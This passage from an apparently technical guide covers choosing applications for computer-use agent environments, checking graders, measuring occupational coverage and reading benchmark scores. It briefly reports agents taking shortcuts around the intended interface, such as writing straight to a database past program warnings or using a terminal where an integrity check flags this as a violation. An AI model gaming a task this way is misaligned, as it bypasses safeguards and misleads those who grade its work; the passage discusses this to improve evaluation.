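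Commands save time but don't suit every program. Wei and colleagues had to exclude 19 of their 33 applications from a comparison of command and screen use because the tasks didn't suit a command line. On the remaining 14, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 67.2% of the tasks by command in an average of 141 seconds, and 73.0% through the screen in 622 seconds. *HybridCUA* (2026), which describes another agent trained on both interfaces, lists the availability and stability of commands as its first limitation.

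A developer should therefore keep the rule for applications that take up a slot, but also allow useful command-line tools in the sandbox. In one CUA-Universe task, an agent failed to rotate a video with the media player's commands, used the command-line tool ffmpeg instead, and then opened the player's audio settings as the task required. The access screen would reject ffmpeg as an application, but it is useful alongside one.

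The developer also has to decide what the agent may use for each task. An agent with full access to the OpenEMR sandbox could write Fadel's vaccination straight into the database, and a grading script that reads the database would accept it. No clinic would give a nurse or an agent that access, and the shortcut bypasses any warnings the program would have shown. Gym-Anything treats such shortcuts as violations. In one task, an agent that couldn't operate the required script editor wrote a nearly complete script in the terminal instead, and Gym-Anything's integrity check flagged this. In CUA-Universe, using the terminal could have been the right choice.

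### When to drop an application

Developers can find some problems before anyone writes a task by restoring the application repeatedly. If it opens on different screens across twenty restores, or sometimes on an error message, agents will get different scores for the same actions. An application that is still unreliable after a few rounds of repair should be dropped, however high its economic weight.

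An application should also be dropped if the creation agent keeps falling back on placeholder data and a person can't find better data. The five seed tasks are a good point at which to decide, because if nobody can write five realistic tasks with the available data, generating 75 more won't help.

Repeated failure by agents is harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash scored near zero on about a quarter of Gym-Anything's long tasks. Either a hard program or a broken environment can produce such scores. Someone who knows the software should try two or three of the failed tasks. If they succeed, the application is worth keeping because it requires an ability the agent lacks. If they also fail, the environment needs to be repaired or removed.

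The developer can check grading in a similar way, by having people grade a sample of attempts and counting the failures that the grader passed. These errors do the most damage in reinforcement learning. The sample can't be very small, because a grader that rejects all 30 failed attempts in a sample could still pass as many as 10% of failed attempts overall.

An application that is unsuitable for training can still be useful for testing. A five-minute restart and grading by a person are practical for a test with a hundred attempts, but not for a training run with tens of thousands. If a program resets slowly or only an expert can judge the work done in it, it may be best to hold it out for testing and train on the next usable program in the same category.

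## Measuring how much work and ability the selection covers

A developer with a few dozen working environments knows which programs are in the set, but not how much of people's work those programs represent. Occupational coverage expresses this as a percentage, but a different method of matching tasks to categories of work can double or halve the figure.

### Coverage as a share of categories

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, applied this measure to 43 tests of AI agents with a total of 72,342 tasks. They used two lists from O\*NET. The first divides work into 23 job families, or domains (the 22 civilian SOC major groups plus military jobs), and each family into occupations and tasks. The second has 41 general work activities (such as getting information), which the paper calls skills.

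For a set of tasks *E* and a list *T*, coverage is

*c*(*E*, *T*) = |*φ*(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|

where *φ*(*E*) is the set of different categories that the tasks reach and *P*(*T*) is the set of all categories in the list. Together, the 43 tests reach 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills.

These percentages correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills. A finer list would give much lower figures. The domain list includes 743 occupations that involve computer use, so a test containing only accountants' tasks could cover one family in 23 (4.3%) but one occupation in 743 (0.1%). The level of detail may also vary within the paper. The skill list has a coarser level with nine groups, and three of the paper's skill figures match a whole number of groups out of nine but not a whole number of skills out of 41. One of these is the 44.4% for the test TravelPlanner, which matches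 four of nine.

GPT-5 did the matching. To limit the cost, the researchers gave it only 10,288 of the tasks. They added tasks from each test in batches of five until further batches added almost no new categories. In a check of 90 examples, human annotators and the model agreed about 90% of the time.

That is good enough for counting tasks but less so for measuring coverage, because a single task is enough to cover a category. If a model mislabels 10% of 300 tasks, any one of the 30 wrong labels can fill a category that should be empty. Labelling errors are more likely to raise coverage than to lower it. Requiring at least five tasks per category would keep many of these errors from counting as coverage.

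### The work that the tests leave out

Counting the tasks in each category is more informative than checking whether it has any. Some job families with mostly digital work have very few tasks.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Computing and mathematics dominate the examples, although Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues estimate that they account for only 7.6% of US employment. The Anthropic figure quoted earlier was 4%, so the two sources must count employment differently, but the tests overrepresent the field by either count. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and check.

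The imbalance comes partly from the choice of tests. At least eight of the 43 are software engineering tests such as SWE-bench, in which the agent repairs code and needs no graphical program. A developer of computer-use environments should therefore compare a new set with tests like OSWorld and WebArena rather than with all 43.

Some gaps call for different tasks rather than more software. Managers spend much of their time in e-mail, calendars and spreadsheets, which most collections already include, but tasks in which the agent has to settle conflicting requests or decide whom to ask are missing. The skill results show the same gap, with examples clustered in "getting information" and "working with computers" and few that involve interacting with other people. The access screen makes this worse by removing Slack and Zoom.

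Tests can also cover a field but include only simple work from it. The researchers divided agents' attempts into small, meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts on a slide, and measured complexity by counting them. Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had little or no work that took more than six steps.

### Two counts of the same tests

Aggarwal and colleagues also counted the occupation groups in earlier tests, and their results are often very different.

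| Test | Count by Aggarwal and colleagues | Count by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 3 of 22 (14%) | 7 of 23 (30.4%) |
| WebArena | 5 of 22 (23%) | 9 of 23 (39.1%) |
| VisualWebArena | 1 of 22 (5%) | 7 of 23 (30.4%) |
| Mind2Web | 7 of 22 (32%) | 7 of 23 (30.4%) |
| GDPval | 13 of 22 (59%) | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |

Aggarwal and colleagues include a group only if its workers would routinely use the applications and the tasks directly simulate their work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues asked GPT-5 for every relevant category, and 77.1% of the examples matched more than one domain. A task to total a shop's monthly sales in a spreadsheet could count for both sales and finance under this broader rule, but it might count for neither under Aggarwal and colleagues' rule, because any office worker could do it.

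Only GDPval has a higher count under the stricter rule than under the looser one. Its groups are largely known in advance because it starts from named occupations. The lower count suggests that a model reading only the task descriptions can miss some of these groups.

Either rule is acceptable, but a percentage means very little unless the reader knows which rule produced it. A developer could report that OSWorld covers 14% or 30% of occupation groups and cite a paper for either figure.

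### How browser settings become food service

In the same table, Aggarwal and colleagues credit their own collection with 22 of 22 groups. They describe a strict count for the table but support this figure with a different method. Gemini 3 Flash read each task, named an occupation that would do it as part of its regular work, and assigned that occupation to a group.

One of the tasks counted as food preparation and serving asks the agent to import bookmarks in Chrome on a wine cellar's computer and sort them into four folders. The model labeled the occupation as sommelier. A similar task about browser settings on a ship's bridge counts as transportation, and one on a printing firm's computer counts as production. All three give the agent practice in configuring Chrome.

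The labels are also inconsistent. In two tasks for the dive log Subsurface, the agent edits the same dive from 4 December 2010, changing the name of the diver's buddy in one and adding a 4.5 kg weight in the other. The model attributed both tasks to a commercial diver but put the first in the construction category and the second in transportation.

Many instructions begin by assigning the agent a role, such as probation officer or paralegal. A model that names the occupation for such an instruction may only be repeating the role the task writer assigned. A writer could therefore cover all 22 groups with one spreadsheet program by changing only the opening sentence of the instructions.

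The collection does contain software made for particular trades. In the restaurant till program Floreant POS, the agent sets up burger toppings and their prices. In farmOS Field Kit, it records an egg harvest. The claim of broad coverage is partly right, but the count of 22 doesn't distinguish these tasks from the sommelier's bookmarks.

### Stricter checks

A better report would start with the number of distinct tools made for each group's work. Chrome and LibreOffice Calc would each count once, as general software, no matter how many occupations appear in their tasks.

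The developer should also check whether the tasks are specific to the occupation. A simple test is to rewrite an instruction for another trade. If "wine cellar" becomes "law office" and the agent still needs the same clicks and the same judgement, the task is general. One borderline case is a Calc task, labelled as a baker's, in which the agent scales a recipe from 24 cookies to 75 and rounds the eggs up. The rounding is a kitchen rule, but the instruction states it, so the agent needs no knowledge of baking.

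Finally, the developer can estimate how much of a group's computer work the software supports. For group *g*, this is

share<sub>*g*</sub> = Σ<sub>*c* in the set</sub> *w<sub>g,c</sub>* / Σ<sub>all *c*</sub> *w<sub>g,c</sub>*

where *w<sub>g,c</sub>* is the economic weight of software category *c* within the group. As before, categories are safer than products, and a substitute should count only for the part of the work it supports.

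Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has 60 food service tasks, 30 in a browser, 18 in a spreadsheet and 12 in a till program. Three of the spreadsheet tasks need knowledge of the trade. Tills account for 40% of computer work in food service, staff scheduling for 25%, spreadsheets for 15%, stock ordering for 15% and browsers for 5%.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one task | Covered |
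| Distinct tools made for the group | 1 |
| Tasks specific to the occupation | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Economic weight of the categories | 60% |

The first row gives the developer no reason to act. The other rows show that scheduling and ordering are missing and that half of the tasks are in software that accounts for 5% of the work. Because the weights are uncertain, the developer should use the 60% figure to make decisions about large gaps, not to choose between a selection that covers 60% and one that covers 65%.

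*OSWorld 2.0* matches its tasks to occupations and uses wages to estimate the dollar value of the work they represent. Document preparation accounts for 23.8% of that value, software and databases for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%. These figures show how the value of the included work is divided, but not how much work the test leaves out.

A small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* after studying tutorials and trying the software. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but were expensive. An outsider can learn which buttons a program has more easily than which mistakes its users worry about, so a few practitioners should review the tasks for each specialised program.

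### Pass rates by type of software

Occupations are an indirect guide to what an agent can do. Filling in a form requires much the same ability from an agent whether the task belongs to a nurse or a clerk, while measuring a scan for a radiologist requires a different one. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also compared pass rates across their classes of visual complexity and specialised knowledge.

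Programs of low visual complexity, such as WordPress and OpenEMR, consist mainly of forms and text. Those of medium complexity, such as VS Code, have several panels, tables or charts. Those of high complexity include Blender, QGIS and 3D Slicer. The table shows the share of test tasks completed in full.

| Type of software | Gemini 3 Flash | Two-billion-parameter model after distillation |
|---|---|---|
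| Low visual complexity | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| High visual complexity | 21.6% | 1.3% |
| General | 25.6% | 6.4% |
| Specialised | 19.9% | 2.2% |

Before distillation, the small model completed 3.2% of the tasks in the low class and none in the high class. Distillation therefore improved its results in every class, but mostly on tasks involving forms and text.

Gemini's results are more even, and it did slightly worse in the medium class, at 20.9%, than in the high class. If the roughly 2,500 test tasks are spread evenly over the programs, about 400 are in the high class, and chance could explain the 3.7-point gap between high and low. The gap between general and specialised software is less likely to be due to chance, because each half would have about 1,250 tasks.

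The small model's pass rate on specialised software is about a third of its rate on general software, while Gemini's is more than three-quarters of its general rate. Gemini loses more in percentage points, 5.7 against 4.2, so which model has the bigger problem with specialised software depends on whether the drop is measured in relative or absolute terms. The pass rate itself is more useful for judging whether an agent is usable in a specialised program, and it is low for both models.

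The classes describe programs rather than individual tasks. One GIMP task is just to apply a filter that makes a picture blocky. This takes a few menu clicks, but the task counts as highly complex because GIMP does. Labelling the tasks themselves would probably show larger differences.

### What an average score hides

Only 16% of the programs are in the high visual class. If Gemini lost all ability to use these programs, its overall pass rate would fall from 22.6% to about 19%. The same loss would lower the small model's pass rate by only 0.2 points. The overall pass rate can therefore stay almost the same while an agent loses, or never acquires, the abilities that niche tools were included to train.

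Two models with the same average can also have different strengths. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each earned about 49% of the available partial credit. GPT-5.5 did better on tasks that required visual and spatial precision (51.2 to 43.9), while Claude Opus 4.7 did better on tasks where the agent had to decide when to ask the user a question (52.0 to 43.1). The second comparison is based on only six tasks, compared with 45 for the first, so it could easily change with a different set of tasks.

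Task length also affects the score. Both models completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. A set with many short tasks would have produced a much higher average from the same agents.

A score can even count an ability the agent never used. *OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes a train-ticket purchase task in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus skipped the website and sent the order straight to its programming interface. Steelman Labs has an interest in such examples because it is promoting its own approach to operating interfaces, but the *OSWorld 2.0* figure supports its point.

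*OSWorld 2.0* examined attempts by three models and recorded, for each difficulty in a task, whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never faced it. The last label includes cases where the agent took a shortcut or failed for an unrelated reason. Any developer can do the same with a sample of attempts. If a collection has 45 visual tasks but the agent completes 30 of them by script, only the other 15 test its ability to use what is on the screen.

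### CUA-World-Long

Aggarwal and colleagues also built a harder test, CUA-World-Long, with one long task for each of 200 programs. For each program, a coding agent studied where a strong agent had failed and wrote a new task around those weaknesses. The task had to resemble real work and have an objectively checkable result. The rules also flagged as suspect any task that needed more than 250 words to describe, to keep the coding agent from merely chaining hundreds of easy steps.

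The results from April 2026 are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | 500 steps, $5 limit | 2,000 steps, no cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-5.4 ranked last with a $5 cost limit and first without it. It reached the limit within about 100 steps, while its unlimited attempts took an average of 242 steps and cost about $18. The limited run mostly measured what each model could do for $5, which is useful to a buyer but is weak evidence of which software the model can operate.

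Aggarwal and colleagues also had a second model review each attempt when the agent declared it finished. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 11.5% to 14.0%.

The test has one task per program, so no program dominates the score, but the results can't show whether an agent is good at any particular program. Even results for groups of programs are imprecise. A pass rate near 27% on the 34 visually complex programs would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The tasks also target the weaknesses of early 2026 agents, so newer models may find them easier than equally long tasks written without those agents in mind.

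### Current results and what they cover

The newest models came out in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions better vision. The scores below are for earlier models, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

| Test | Software and work included | Scores |
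|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Office programs, browser, e-mail, image editor, media player, code editor | Claude Opus 4.8: 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 tasks in seven professional fields, in desktop software and 31 self-hosted websites | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6%; Claude Opus 5: 70.2%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | More than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% |
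| CUA-World-Long | One task in each of 200 programs | GPT-5.4: 27.5% |

OSWorld-Verified has little room left to separate strong agents. Xie and colleagues measured human performance on the original version at 72.36%, when the best model scored 12.24%. The test is still a reasonable check that an agent can handle everyday software, and a sudden drop in score would be a warning. A further gain of two points would be almost no evidence of ability at specialised work.

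OSWorld 2.0 covers much more, including video editing, computer-aided design, reference management, insurance claims and visa applications. Research, education and creative production make up over 40% of its tasks. The GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Claude Opus 5 score from TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*. These scores are hard to compare with the June results because the test can be scored in two ways. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% counting only completed tasks and 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI doesn't specify which measure its 72.6% uses, so agents improved in three months by about 18 points if it includes partial credit, or by 52 if it counts only completed tasks.

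Agents' Last Exam covers the widest range of professional work among these tests. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, experts supplied the tasks, which come from 13 industry clusters and run on Windows and Linux. Steelman Labs puts the best result in July 2026 at 26.2%. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, more than twice as high.

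That gain could have little to do with operating graphical software. Agents can also use a command line, code and web access, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. If the full test has the same mix, an agent could fail all of those tasks and still score up to 66%. A developer of computer-use environments therefore needs the score for the mainly graphical tasks rather than the total score.

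For most niche software, developers will have to run their own test. GPT-5.4 cost $18 per attempt in April, and at that price, running all of CUA-World-Long once would cost about $3,600. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks in one farm record system would cost half as much and give far more information about that program.
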